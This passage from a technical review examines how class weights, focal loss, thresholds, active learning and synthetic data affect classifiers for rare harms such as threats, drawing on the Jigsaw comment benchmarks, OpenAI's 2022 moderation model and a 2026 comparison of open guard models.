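| Focal loss | 0.9818 | 88.4% | 40.2% | 0.552 | 0.465 |
| Log loss with class weights | 0.9809 | 92.3% | 32.8% | 0.485 | 0.354 |
| Focal loss with class weights | 0.9809 | 92.5% | 33.0% | 0.486 | 0.361 |

Focal loss gave RoBERTa the highest ROC AUC in the benchmark, but only by 0.0005 over ordinary log loss. It also raised precision and lowered recall, both slightly. Duchêne and colleagues conclude that none of the alternatives improved on ordinary log loss.

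Class weights raised recall by more than three percentage points and lowered precision by between five and seven. The ROC AUC hardly changed, so the weighted classifiers ranked comments about as well as the unweighted ones but flagged more of them. Lowering the threshold on the unweighted classifier would probably have had the same effect.

Even without class weights, though, the classifier was already biased toward flagging comments, because Duchêne's team had kept only 10% of the comments with no harm label in the training set. They left the test set unchanged. By Elkan's theorem, a score of 50% after this undersampling corresponds to a true probability of roughly 9%, which is the right threshold if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The undersampling helps explain why about three in five flags were wrong even without weights. It also means we can't tell from the benchmark how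 class weights would perform on the original data.

The results also contain very little information about threats. The published recall and precision pool all six categories, and threats make up only 1.5% of the harm labels in the dataset. RoBERTa could have missed every threat and still had a recall of 88%. The macro F1 provides some indirect evidence, because threats count as much as insults in it. Class weights lowered it by about a quarter, compared with a tenth for the micro F1, so they probably reduced precision most in the rare categories, which have the largest weights. Focal loss also lowered the macro F1 slightly, but raised the micro F1.

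F1 at a fixed threshold can be misleading here. A convolutional network had the best micro F1 in the benchmark, 0.596, although its ROC AUC was only 0.966. Its recall was 78% and its precision 48%. It flagged fewer comments than RoBERTa, which happened to give it a higher F1 at that threshold. RoBERTa might well have beaten it with a better-chosen threshold.

*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) compares human labels on 448,000 of the comments with scores from Perspective, the toxicity classifier that Jigsaw offers to websites. It reports an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.79 for toxicity, but no separate result for threats. The accuracy and F1 can both be right only if at least 14% of the comments were toxic. In the whole dataset 8% are, so the F1 may be too high.

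Perspective also wrongly flagged comments more often when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Duchêne and colleagues found a similar problem in all their classifiers, which had particular trouble telling harmless comments that mentioned Black, white, gay or Muslim people from toxic comments that did not. Elkan's simple rule treats every false alarm as equally harmful, with a single value for c_FP. If an operator lowers the threshold to catch more threats, many of the extra false alarms may fall on people discussing their own identity, and that value would not reflect this.

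### Why reweighting adds no information

Reweighting changes the balance between misses and false alarms, but it can't teach a classifier to recognize kinds of threat that are missing from its training data. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) describes a related problem with logit adjustment, which assumes that examples of a rare class look the same in training and in use. That assumption tends to fail when there are few training examples, because new examples differ too much from them.

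The Wikipedia experiments support this. Juuti and colleagues found that copying existing threats raised recall much less than adding new ones did. Li (2018), in *Application of Recurrent Neural Networks In Toxic Comment Classification*, tried class weights and undersampling on the same data. Both raised recall and lowered precision, and Li concluded that they helped only marginally with the rare categories.

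The ROC AUC of Li's classifier rose slightly, from 0.980 to 0.984 with weights and 0.983 with undersampling. Reweighting can improve the ranking if it leads the classifier to learn different features, for example when a small model can't fit all the data and has to make some errors. But Li's reweighted classifiers also made 6 and 16 passes through the data instead of 4, so the extra training may account for the gain. Developers need new examples for harms that the data don't cover at all, and OpenAI set out to collect such examples for its 2022 moderation model.

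### Weights that wear off in large networks

Class weights may have little effect on how often a network predicts each class if training goes on long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many pictures the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had largely disappeared, and networks trained with very different class weights mostly agreed on individual pictures.

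Reweighting can have little effect on a large network because the network can classify all its training examples correctly, and after that it doesn't have to trade one kind of error against another. Training still keeps making the scores more extreme, because this lowers the log loss. For a confidently correct example with margin z, the loss is about e^(−z), and multiplying it by a weight w is the same as reducing the margin by log w. A weight of 422 therefore reduces the margin by about 6, which matters when typical margins are 5 but hardly at all when they are 500.

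Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they trained BERT to recognise paraphrases, but with the most extreme weights the results took more than 100 passes to settle. Developers usually stop after three or four. Duchêne's team stopped after three, which is consistent with the clear effect of their weights. The finding therefore matters mainly to developers who train for unusually long or who expect a weight of 50 to have exactly the same effect as a 2% threshold. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect, but the strength of that effect then depended on the size of the penalty as well as on the weights. Undersampling still affected the results after long training because it removes examples that would otherwise help determine the decision boundary.

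Two later papers explain the finding and limit its scope. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that when a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, weights change how fast training approaches its end point, but not the end point itself. If the classifier can't separate the data, the weights have a lasting effect, which Xu and colleagues describe as shifting the intercept of the boundary. This is close to moving a threshold. A large network can memorise even comments with contradictory labels, so the weights may have no lasting effect on them either. When Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of their pictures, the effect of the weights still faded.

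In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue that class weights lose their effect during training because log loss has an exponential tail. They replaced it with a polynomial tail, such as 1/z, where z is the margin. Multiplying 1/z by a weight is the same as dividing the margin by that weight, so the effect stays proportionate however large the margins become. In tests on two image datasets, their weighted loss beat weighted log loss by up to nine percentage points of accuracy. They also point out that logit adjustment loses its effect in the same way when applied during training. Applying it after training avoids this, because it only moves the threshold. Nobody seems to have tried the polynomial loss on rare kinds of harmful text.

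### Tests on recent language-model classifiers

The most direct recent test, Kang and Mussmann's *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), also used the news comments. Kang and Mussmann gave each comment its own cost, based on how far its raters agreed. By their formula, an error on a comment that all ten raters called toxic costs about seven times as much as an error on one where the raters split six to four. They then measured the share of the total possible cost that each classifier incurred.

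With ordinary training, a logistic regression on word frequencies incurred 1.76% of the cost. Weighting the loss by cost gave 1.79%, and a threshold based on Elkan's rule gave 1.77%. Weighting also made a negligible difference when RoBERTa was fine-tuned. Across this dataset and three others, on injured turkeys, wild plants and high blood pressure, no cost-sensitive method was consistently better than ordinary training.

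Focal loss did much worse, with 5.1% of the cost at γ = 1 and 97% at γ = 2. Random guessing would incur 50%, so the classifier at γ = 2 must have put almost every comment in the wrong class, presumably by calling nearly all of them toxic. Kang and Mussmann attribute the poor results to focal loss giving too little weight to the clear cases, which carry the highest costs in their scheme. That may explain the result at γ = 1, but not the one at γ = 2, especially as Duchêne's RoBERTa worked normally with focal loss on the same comments. Something in the training set-up is a more likely cause.

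These costs don't measure severity, either. A bomb threat that divided the raters would count for less than an obvious insult. Kang and Mussmann found that weighting helped most clearly on artificial data, where the features almost completely determined the costs. They suggest that weighting helps when a classifier can predict the costs from its input. If so, extra weight on threats would help most with the threats that a classifier already recognises.

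Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested class-weighted focal loss on a Polish language model that detects hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The weights raised macro F1 on text similar to the training data but lowered it on a set of 520 adversarial prompts, where they also worsened calibration. The difference may not be robust, because one category had only four positive examples in the adversarial set, and the weighted and unweighted versions performed about equally well on four other test sets.

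Thresholds mattered much more in the same study. A rival classifier, Sójka, had an F1 of 0.088 on a cyberbullying test at its default threshold. Choosing thresholds on separate labelled data raised its F1 to 0.438 without retraining, with a false positive rate of 8.7%. But the results depended on the data used to choose the thresholds. When Górski and colleagues set thresholds for their own classifier on the adversarial prompts, which include almost no safe text, it flagged every safe message as crime. Choosing thresholds on a mixture of safe and harmful text lowered the false positive rate on safe text to 5.5%, but the classifier then caught fewer of the adversarial prompts.

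Some developers change which examples count as negative instead of weighting the loss. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a guard model with 14 harm categories, uses safe conversations as negative examples for every category. A harmful conversation counts as a negative example for at most one unrelated category, and training ignores its other missing labels. This avoids penalising the model for giving a fraud conversation a high score for illegal activity when the labellers just didn't mark that category. A category can't have more of these extra negatives than positive examples, which keeps them from dominating training for the rare categories.

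## OpenAI's 2022 moderation model

Reweighting can't supply missing examples, so developers have to find them or write them. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI did both for the moderation classifier it released in 2022. It is the most detailed published account of collecting training data for rare harms.

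In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, 0.04% (one in 2,500) involved self-harm and 0.017% (about one in 5,900) contained hateful threats. People would have to read about 2.8 million random prompts to collect 478 hateful threats, the number of threats in the Wikipedia training set.

### Severe subcategories inside broader ones

The taxonomy has five broad categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Three of these have graded levels:

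| Broad category | Harmless level | Middle levels | Most severe level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Medical or educational material | Erotic content; sexual acts that could be illegal | Sexual content involving minors |
| Hate | Neutral statements about a group; quotation with commentary | Derogatory stereotypes | Threats or calls for violence against a group |
| Violence | Neutral depictions in context | Threats or support for violence | Extremely graphic violence |

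The classifier gives eight scores, one for each of the five broad categories and one for each of the three most severe levels. Every hateful threat also counts as hate.

Markov and colleagues wanted severity levels because a call to kill a group can have very different consequences from a claim that its members are dishonest. The levels also reduced disagreement among labellers because there was a level for borderline cases.

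The taxonomy's levels match severity only roughly. "I will kill you" falls in the middle level of violence, below a gory passage, although missing a real threat would usually be worse than missing gore. Threats against one person, the category that was hard to detect on Wikipedia, have no score of their own.

### Choosing what people label

OpenAI's main tool was active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose the items that people label next. Markov and colleagues compared it with random sampling. They started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds with each method. In each round they did the following:

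1. They trained a classifier on the labelled data collected so far and measured its AUPRC on a validation set of about 5,500 items from production traffic, the text that OpenAI's systems handle in real use.
2. They used the classifier to score 500,000 random items from production traffic.
3. They selected about 2,000 of these items, had people label them, and added them to the training data.

Active learning selected items for the batch in three ways. Some were drawn at random, which kept that part of the data representative. Others were drawn at random from those that scored above a threshold in some category and were therefore likely to be harmful. The rest had scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Either label on these items gives the classifier new information, unlike a harmless label on an item that already scores 0.01.

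The team then used metadata to adjust the mix, weighting each source in proportion to the square root of its number of samples. A source with 100 times as many samples as another would get only about 10 times the weight, which kept the largest sources from filling the batch.

The table shows what people found in the selected items. The last two columns are calculated for a batch of 2,000.

| Category | Share, random sampling | Share, active learning | Examples per batch, random | Examples per batch, active |
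|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 | 511 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 5 | 48 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 3 | 62 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 0.6 | 13 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 10 | 198 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 5 | 85 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11 | 128 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 | 37 |

Active learning increased the share of hateful threats 22-fold, more than for any other category, but this number is rough. If the random samples came from three batches of 2,000, then 0.03% is about two hateful threats, and one more or one fewer would change the ratio a lot. The shares of self-harm and hateful threats in the random samples are about twice the 0.04% and 0.017% that the same paper gives for user prompts, which also suggests that such estimates are uncertain.

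With the same amount of human labelling, active learning improved the AUPRC more than the other method did in every category. Markov and colleagues report gains of up to ten times for rare categories. Since AUPRC can't exceed 1, a tenfold gain means the classifier started at 0.1 or lower.

Thirteen hateful threats per batch is still a small share of those available, since the 500,000 scored items would have contained between 85 and 150 at a prevalence of 0.017% to 0.03%. Active learning also tends to find harm that resembles the classifier's training examples. A threat in unfamiliar words may score close to zero, so that only the random part of the batch can include it. Even a fully random batch would contain a hateful threat less than half the time. Markov and colleagues call their strategy quite simple and say they didn't try to select for diversity because of the computation required.

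However, active learning has one advantage over the undersampling that Duchêne's team used on the news comments. Undersampling inflates the estimated probability of harm, but active learning selects items by score, before anyone knows the label, so in principle it doesn't change the probability that a given text is harmful. This holds even though about 40% of the selected items were harmful, compared with 3.4% of random ones.

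### Public, synthetic and production data

In a separate experiment, Markov and colleagues compared kinds of training data. They began with about 90,000 public examples from academic datasets and web pages, then added 69,000 synthetic examples, and finally 60,000 labelled items from production traffic. They also tried adding 100,000 unlabelled production items to the public data. The table gives the AUPRC on production traffic, averaged over three training runs.

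| Category | Public | Public and unlabelled production | Public and synthetic | Public, synthetic and labelled production |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.759 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
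| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.369 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

The numbers in each row come from the same validation set, so differences in prevalence don't affect them. Labelled production data helped every category, self-harm the most. Synthetic data brought a larger gain than production data only for sexual content involving minors. But Markov and colleagues always added production data after synthetic data, so the experiment can't show how much production data would have helped without the synthetic data.

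Public data did poorly partly because it differed so much from production traffic. Production items were much longer and often contained several worked examples before the request, while most public examples were short texts from sites such as Wikipedia and Twitter. The classifier also learned false cues from public data. It gave high hate scores to text with a "#", probably because many of the hateful examples were tweets. It also treated the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful on its own, after training on 21 examples that contained it, 17 of them hateful.

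The unlabelled data helped through a method called domain adversarial training. A second network, the critic, sees the features that the main network extracts from each text, and learns to score public and production texts differently. The gap between its average scores is

$$L_d=\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{public}}\,f_d(f_z(x))-\mathbb{E}_{\text{production}}\,f_d(f_z(x))\,\right|$$

where f_z(x) stands for the features of text x and f_d for the critic's score. The main network learns to keep its classification errors low and this gap small, with a weight of 0.01 on the gap. It therefore comes to rely on features that look alike in both kinds of text.

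For graphic violence, this raised the AUPRC from 0.165 to 0.453 without any new labels, slightly above the 0.443 the classifier reached with all the synthetic and labelled production data. The main cause of the low score therefore can't have been a shortage of labelled examples, which existed but came from the wrong kind of text. For self-harm, the unlabelled data raised the AUPRC to 0.281 and labels more than doubled that, so the classifier probably did lack relevant examples. Once the classifier had labelled production data, domain adversarial training still helped graphic violence (0.443 to 0.533), but it made almost no difference to self-harm and slightly lowered the scores for hate and violence.

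### When synthetic data helped

OpenAI used synthetic data for three purposes. Hardly any public datasets on self-harm or graphic violence existed when the project started, so the team had GPT-3 write examples. A template for self-harm examples set the narrator, the writing level and the type of text, and required one random word for variety. It also banned the phrase "self-harm", presumably to make the classifier learn other signs. These texts were enough to train a first classifier and the people who would label later data.

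Some subcategories still had very few examples after several rounds of active learning. For these, Markov and colleagues showed the language model real examples, asked it for similar texts and had people label the results. They say this brought a nontrivial improvement but give no figure.

The team also wrote sentence templates to correct false associations. An early classifier had rated "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The templates put either a demographic group or a random object, such as a black blanket, into sentences like "[subject] is selfish". The team labeled only the sentences about people as hateful, so the classifier had to learn that neither the group's name nor the insult was enough by itself to make a sentence hateful. Adding 69,000 curated examples raised the AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551.

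These appear to be the synthetic examples in the table. If most of them were about hate, it is not surprising that they did little for self-harm, which scored 0.086, or that the score for graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093. It is less clear why they helped so much with sexual content involving minors. The self-harm score is weak evidence of how well synthetic examples of self-harm would work.

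Adding a large amount of synthetic data made the classifier worse. Markov and colleagues generated twice as many synthetic texts as they had labelled examples, and labelled them automatically according to what the prompt had asked for. They suspect that the wrong labels caused the decline, and point out that earlier studies with better results had started with few or no labelled examples.

This fits Juuti's experiment, in which unchecked threats generated by GPT-2 helped, but were added to only 25 real ones. OpenAI had far more good data for bad synthetic examples to spoil. If its 60,000 production items contained as large a share of hateful threats as the active-learning batches, they included about 400. If 1% of 100,000 generated texts were mislabeled as hateful threats, those 1,000 false examples would outnumber the real ones. Wrong labels therefore do the most damage in rare categories,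 and developers of weapons classifiers, who also use synthetic text, face the same risk.

### Whether the severe subcategories did worse

OpenAI couldn't release its production data, so it published a separate test set of 1,680 texts. On this set, each severe subcategory had a lower AUPRC than its parent category. Sexual content involving minors scored 0.76, compared with 0.97 for sexual content. Hateful threats scored 0.73, compared with 0.80 for hate, and graphic violence scored 0.61, compared with 0.74 for violence.

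Lower prevalence could account for gaps like these. One can roughly estimate how much lower it would have to be by treating each AUPRC as the precision at a single threshold and applying the formula that links precision to prevalence. Prevalence alone would explain the gap for sexual content if material involving minors were a tenth as common as sexual content overall. Hateful threats would have to be about two thirds as common as hate, and graphic violence about half as common as violence.

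In random production traffic, the actual ratios were about a sixth, a sixth and a half. If the public test set had the same ratios, the classifier would have been better at recognising hateful threats than hate in general, about as good with graphic violence as with violence, and worse with sexual content involving minors than with sexual content in general. But the test set consists of web pages and model-generated texts, so its ratios may be quite different. According to OpenAI's description of the dataset, some texts also lack labels for some categories, which means it is unknown whether those categories apply.

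The production results look better for the severe subcategories. With all the training data, hateful threats scored 0.851, slightly above hate at 0.843, although they were about five times rarer. Sexual content involving minors scored 0.911 and sexual content 0.943, a much smaller gap than the difference in prevalence would produce. Graphic violence scored 0.443, far below violence at 0.640. It was also about half as common, and by the same rough calculation, that difference would lower a precision of 64% to between 42% and 48%. So none of the three pairs shows that the classifier was worse at recognising the severe material.

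Harassment had the second-lowest score, 0.453. It was the second most common category in random traffic, after sexual content, and much of it is fairly mild. OpenAI left the category out of the first public release because it needed more work. Whether a message is harassment often depends on who is speaking to whom, so an unclear category boundary is a more likely cause of the low score than a shortage of examples. Hateful threats may be easier to detect because they tend to combine the name of a group with violent words.

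The reliability of these scores depends on how many examples of each category the validation set contained, and Markov and colleagues don't say how they chose its 5,500 or so items. A random sample would have included only one or two hateful threats. With two, the AUPRC is 1 if they rank first and second, but 0.75 if they rank first and fourth, so the score of 0.851 would mean almost nothing. If the team chose the validation items the same way as the active-learning batches, the set would have contained about 37 hateful threats and 170 examples of hate. Even then, a classifier that caught 31 of the 37 threats could have a true recall anywhere from about 69% to 92%. Averaging three training runs doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because every run used the same validation set.

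Differences between taxonomies also make it harder to compare the model with other classifiers. Markov and colleagues also tested their classifier and Jigsaw's Perspective on 5,000 of the Wikipedia comments. The OpenAI taxonomy has no category for threats, so they used its violence score instead. That score had an AUPRC of 0.61 on threats, compared with 0.75 for Perspective. Perspective also did better on three of the other four Wikipedia categories compared, but OpenAI's classifier did better in every comparable category on OpenAI's own test set. A random sample of 5,000 comments would contain about 15 threats, so the gap on threats may be partly due to chance.

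### Auditing labels for rare categories

A random audit would rarely find wrong labels in a rare category. A random sample of 1,000 items would usually contain no hateful threats, and labellers who missed every hateful threat would still agree with the auditors on almost every item.

Markov and colleagues therefore audited each category separately. For each one, auditors checked 10 items that the labellers had marked as harmful, to find harmless items marked by mistake. They also checked 10 items that the classifier had rated more than 50% likely to be harmful, to find harmful items the labellers had missed. The team then calculated the labellers' F1 score in each category, treating the auditors' labels as correct, and retrained labellers where the score was poor.

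With 20 items per category, one audit can reveal serious confusion but can't measure the error rate precisely. If auditors confirm 8 of 10 harmful labels, the true share of correct labels could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The method also misses any harm that both the labellers and the classifier overlook, because such items don't enter either group. It therefore probably overestimates how much of the harm labellers find. Regular audits would reduce the uncertainty from small samples, but they would still miss the harm that both overlook.

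As a second check for mistakes in the training data, the team split the data into halves, trained a classifier on each, and had each classifier score the half it had not seen. They flagged items where the classifier's prediction differed from the label. People then reviewed a random portion of the flagged items, and if more than 30% had wrong labels, the team had all the flagged items labelled again. This human review is especially important for rare harms, because a classifier may mispredict a correctly labelled example only because it is unusual, and deleting such examples automatically would remove the ones most useful for training it.

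### OpenAI's classifiers since 2022

OpenAI's current general classifier dates from September 2024. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes a model based on GPT-4o that accepts images in some categories and adds categories for instructions on illegal acts. OpenAI also reports that the scores now better reflect the true probability of harm, which matters to developers who set thresholds according to how much harm each kind of error does.

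OpenAI's published results for this model appear to use the 2022 public test set, with labels added for the new categories. If so, differences in prevalence don't distort the comparison with the 2022 scores. The AUPRC rose from 0.61 to 0.82 for graphic violence, from 0.76 to 0.87 for sexual content involving minors, and from 0.62 to 0.83 for harassment, the weak category in 2022. Hateful threats, a severe category, did not improve (0.73 to 0.71). However, the newer model may have been trained on some of the test texts, which have been public since 2022. OpenAI still uses active learning and targeted synthetic data to build its training set.

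A newer kind of classifier needs no labelled examples because it takes a written policy as input and reasons about whether a text breaks it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends this approach to developers who have too few samples to train a classifier. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers with high recall, then uses a reasoning model to review what they flag. The small classifiers can use a low threshold because people don't have to read every false alarm.

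According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform the gpt-oss-safeguard models. These models have an F1 of 82.9% on the 2022 test set, but OpenAI gives no separate results for the severe subcategories.

In November 2026, OpenAI gave approved organisations access to a dedicated classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Its general classifier covers sexual content involving minors only in text, and OpenAI tells developers in *Build with child safety in mind* that it is no substitute for a dedicated tool. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about as many abusive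 ones. The new classifier's flags would therefore be correct about twice as often, but this comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both tools miss.

Published evaluations of such classifiers are rare. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms had depended on a handful of opaque classifiers to find previously unidentified abuse images.

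## Fourteen open guard models compared in 2026

Many guard models are open, so anyone can download them and run several on the same texts. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 of them on 79,331 English texts and calculated recall for eight harm categories. Eleven are language models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters, from companies such as Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Alibaba. The other three are much smaller BERT-type classifiers trained to detect toxic comments, impolite messages and hate speech.

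The averages for the 11 language models in the table below are calculated from the published results.

| Category | Texts listed | Average recall, all 14 models | Average recall, 11 language models | Best model | Llama Guard | GPT-OSS Safeguard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suicide and self-harm | 173 | 78% | 90% | 99% | 82% | 61% |
| Violence | 6,703 | 71% | 85% | 99% | 81% | 37% |
| Hate speech | 13,697 | 62% | 66% | 89% | 33% | 34% |
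| Sexual content | 11,084 | 59% | 63% | 89% | 30% | 27% |
| Health misinformation | 591 | 57% | 67% | 86% | 57% | 22% |
| Harassment | 23,345 | 54% | 50% | 90% | 19% | 23% |
| Profanity | 5,600 | 51% | 47% | 92% | 12% | 9% |
| Threats | 17,187 | 43% | 46% | 73% | 21% | 11% |

Recall did not consistently fall with severity across the eight categories. Threats had the lowest average recall, and even the best model at detecting them, Alibaba's Qwen Guard, missed more than a quarter. But self-harm and violence, which are also severe, had the highest recall, and profanity, probably the mildest category, had the second lowest.

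The low average for threats also depends on which models are in the comparison. Seven of the 11 language models caught a smaller share of the profanity than of the threats, while the three small classifiers did the reverse. EthicalEye, the toxic-comment classifier, caught 92% of the profanity and 90% of the harassment, but only 44% of the threats and 19% of the violence. Without the small classifiers, the averages are almost equal, at 46% for threats and 47% for profanity.

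### Threats as another classifier defines them

Harsh and colleagues took their texts from four public datasets. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of snippets from web pages, supplied 67,521 of them, including most of the threats and profanity. BeaverTails supplied 11,553 harmful texts labeled by human annotators, including all 173 on self-harm. The other 257 are requests from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which researchers use to test whether chatbots refuse.

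The labels come from scores by Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, not from human readers. Each snippet has a prompt and a continuation, and Perspective scored both for several kinds of toxicity, including threats. Harsh and colleagues averaged the two scores for each kind and labeled the snippet unsafe if the highest average was above 0.5. Recall on threats therefore measures how often a guard model agrees with Perspective. If Perspective missed a threat, detecting it doesn't raise a guard model's recall.

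Many of the labels are close calls. The number of unsafe snippets at different thresholds shows that 57% of the unsafe ones scored between 0.5 and 0.6, and 54% of the harmless ones between 0.4 and 0.5. A small change in Perspective's scoring would have given many of these snippets the opposite label. Recall is higher on the clearer cases. If only snippets above 0.7 count as unsafe, Qwen Guard's recall rises from 80% to 89%, and that of WildGuard, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, rises from 67% to 77%. Llama Guard's rises only from 22% to 29%, so borderline labels can't explain most of its misses.

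The averaging may cause another problem. Harsh and colleagues write that they evaluated only prompts. If this means that the guard models were given only the first half of each snippet, some labels depend on words the models were never given. For example, a snippet that scores 0.2 for its first half and 0.9 for its second averages 0.55. A guard model that passed the harmless first half would then be counted as missing a threat.

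The number of threats is also unclear. The appendix lists 17,187, but the eight category counts add up to 78,380, and only 43,393 of the 79,331 texts are unsafe. Since the sum is close to the total number of texts, the counts probably include harmless texts, filed under the kind of toxicity for which they scored highest. If so, there are fewer unsafe threats than the appendix lists. But even 2,000 would be enough to estimate a recall of 43% to within about two percentage points.

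The self-harm count is more certain, because the published recall values match whole numbers of texts out of 173. MD-Judge, the best model in this category, caught 172. Its true recall on similar texts is probably at least 97%, so the small sample can't explain the gap between self-harm and threats.

### How much of the gap comes from the data

Average recall was 35 percentage points higher for self-harm than for threats. About half of this gap, 17 points, comes from the datasets. Averaged over the 14 models, recall was 69% on all the BeaverTails texts, which include the self-harm texts, and 52% on all the unsafe snippets from RealToxicityPrompts, which include the threats. Recall on self-harm was also about nine points above its dataset's average, and recall on threats was about nine points below its dataset's average, which accounts for the rest of the gap.

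This calculation is rough, because the datasets also contain different kinds of harm. BeaverTails may have a high average partly because it contains a lot of violence, which guard models detect well in every dataset. Separate figures for hate speech recall in each dataset would help settle this, but Harsh and colleagues don't report them.

Comparing categories within one dataset is more informative. Threats, profanity and harassment come mainly from the same snippets, with labels from the same classifier. On average, the 11 language models caught 46% of the threats, 47% of the profanity and 50% of the harassment, so there is little evidence that threats are harder for them to detect than milder abuse from the same source. The toxicity and politeness classifiers, however, both caught only 44% of the threats but more than 80% of the profanity and harassment.

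Wrong labels could also lower the measured recall on threats. Suppose that a share q of the supposed threats are real, and that a guard model flags a share r of the real ones and a share f of the others. Its measured recall is then

$$m = qr + (1-q)f$$

The 11 language models flagged an average of 24% of the harmless snippets, which can serve as an estimate of f. There is no direct measurement of q for these threats, but a study of the social network Bluesky suggests a plausible value. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two researchers reread posts that Bluesky's moderation system of people and software had acted on, and judged 83.7% of them unsafe. If Perspective's threat labels were equally reliable, a measured recall of 46% would correspond to a true recall of about 50%.

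If half the labels were wrong, true recall would be about 68%. Two thirds of the labels would have to be wrong for it to reach 90%, the recall these models achieved on self-harm. Snippets that Perspective wrongly labeled as threats probably look more harmful than ordinary snippets, so f may well be higher than 24%, which would make these corrections smaller. Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

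The self-harm result has a different weakness. All 35,938 harmless texts are snippets from RealToxicityPrompts, so none comes from a set of questions like those in BeaverTails. Chatbot users often have good reasons to mention suicide, such as asking how to support a grieving friend. A guard model that flagged every such question would have perfect recall on self-harm in this benchmark, which would count few of its false alarms.

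### Strict and lenient verdicts

Each guard model gives one verdict per text, and the benchmark uses the same harmless snippets for every category. Thresholds therefore can't explain differences between categories within one model, though they can explain differences between models, because some flag text far more readily than others. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

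| Language model | Recall on threats | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen Guard | 73% | 46% |
| MD-Judge | 68% | 31% |
| Nemotron Safety | 61% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 58% | 33% |
| DynaGuard | 57% | 24% |
| Granite Guardian | 52% | 25% |
| GuardReasoner | 51% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma | 34% | 12% |
| DuoGuard | 24% | 24% |
| Llama Guard | 21% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 11% | 7% |

Much of Qwen Guard's lead comes from flagging snippets readily, including almost half of the harmless ones. GPT-OSS Safeguard has the lowest recall on threats and the lowest false positive rate. DuoGuard caught 77% of the profanity but flagged threats no more often than harmless snippets, so its verdicts did not help distinguish the two. A different cut-off might not fix this failure to recognise threats.

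Qwen Guard's result depends heavily on the cut-off between safe and unsafe. The model labels each text safe, unsafe or controversial. Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe, arguing that an operator must either block a text or allow it. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen Guard's recall over all categories would have dropped from 84% to 47%, and its rank from first to tenth. Its false positive rate would also have dropped, from 46% to 7%. At about the same false positive rate, GPT-OSS Safeguard caught only 25% of the unsafe texts.

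The benchmark ranks models by recall because Harsh and colleagues consider a miss more dangerous than a false alarm, and they call models with low recall dangerously conservative. But more than half of the benchmark's texts are unsafe, and very few platforms have a proportion near that. In the Bluesky study, 2.7% of randomly chosen posts were unsafe. At that prevalence, with the recall and false positive rate from the benchmark, only about 5% of Qwen Guard's flags would be correct, or 16% if "controversial" counted as safe. The real figures would probably be better, because ordinary posts are less borderline than the benchmark's texts. Even so, an operator who has people review every flag might reasonably prefer a model with lower recall.

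### Categories missing from models and tests

Harsh and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard relies on keywords. It missed 19% of the texts in the categories they call explicit and 83% in those they call implicit. These figures match the averages for violence and self-harm, and for harassment, profanity and threats, respectively. Profanity is an odd category to call implicit, though, since a list of swear words would catch most of it, whereas Llama Guard missed 88%.

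A better explanation is that Meta didn't design Llama Guard to detect profanity. The model uses a list of 14 hazards from the industry group MLCommons. The list includes violent crime, hate and self-harm but has no category for profanity. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety, whose taxonomy names profanity, caught 85% of it. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found a similar effect when testing four dedicated guard models and several general-purpose models on the same items. The dedicated models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose ones, but several missed more harm outside their documented categories.

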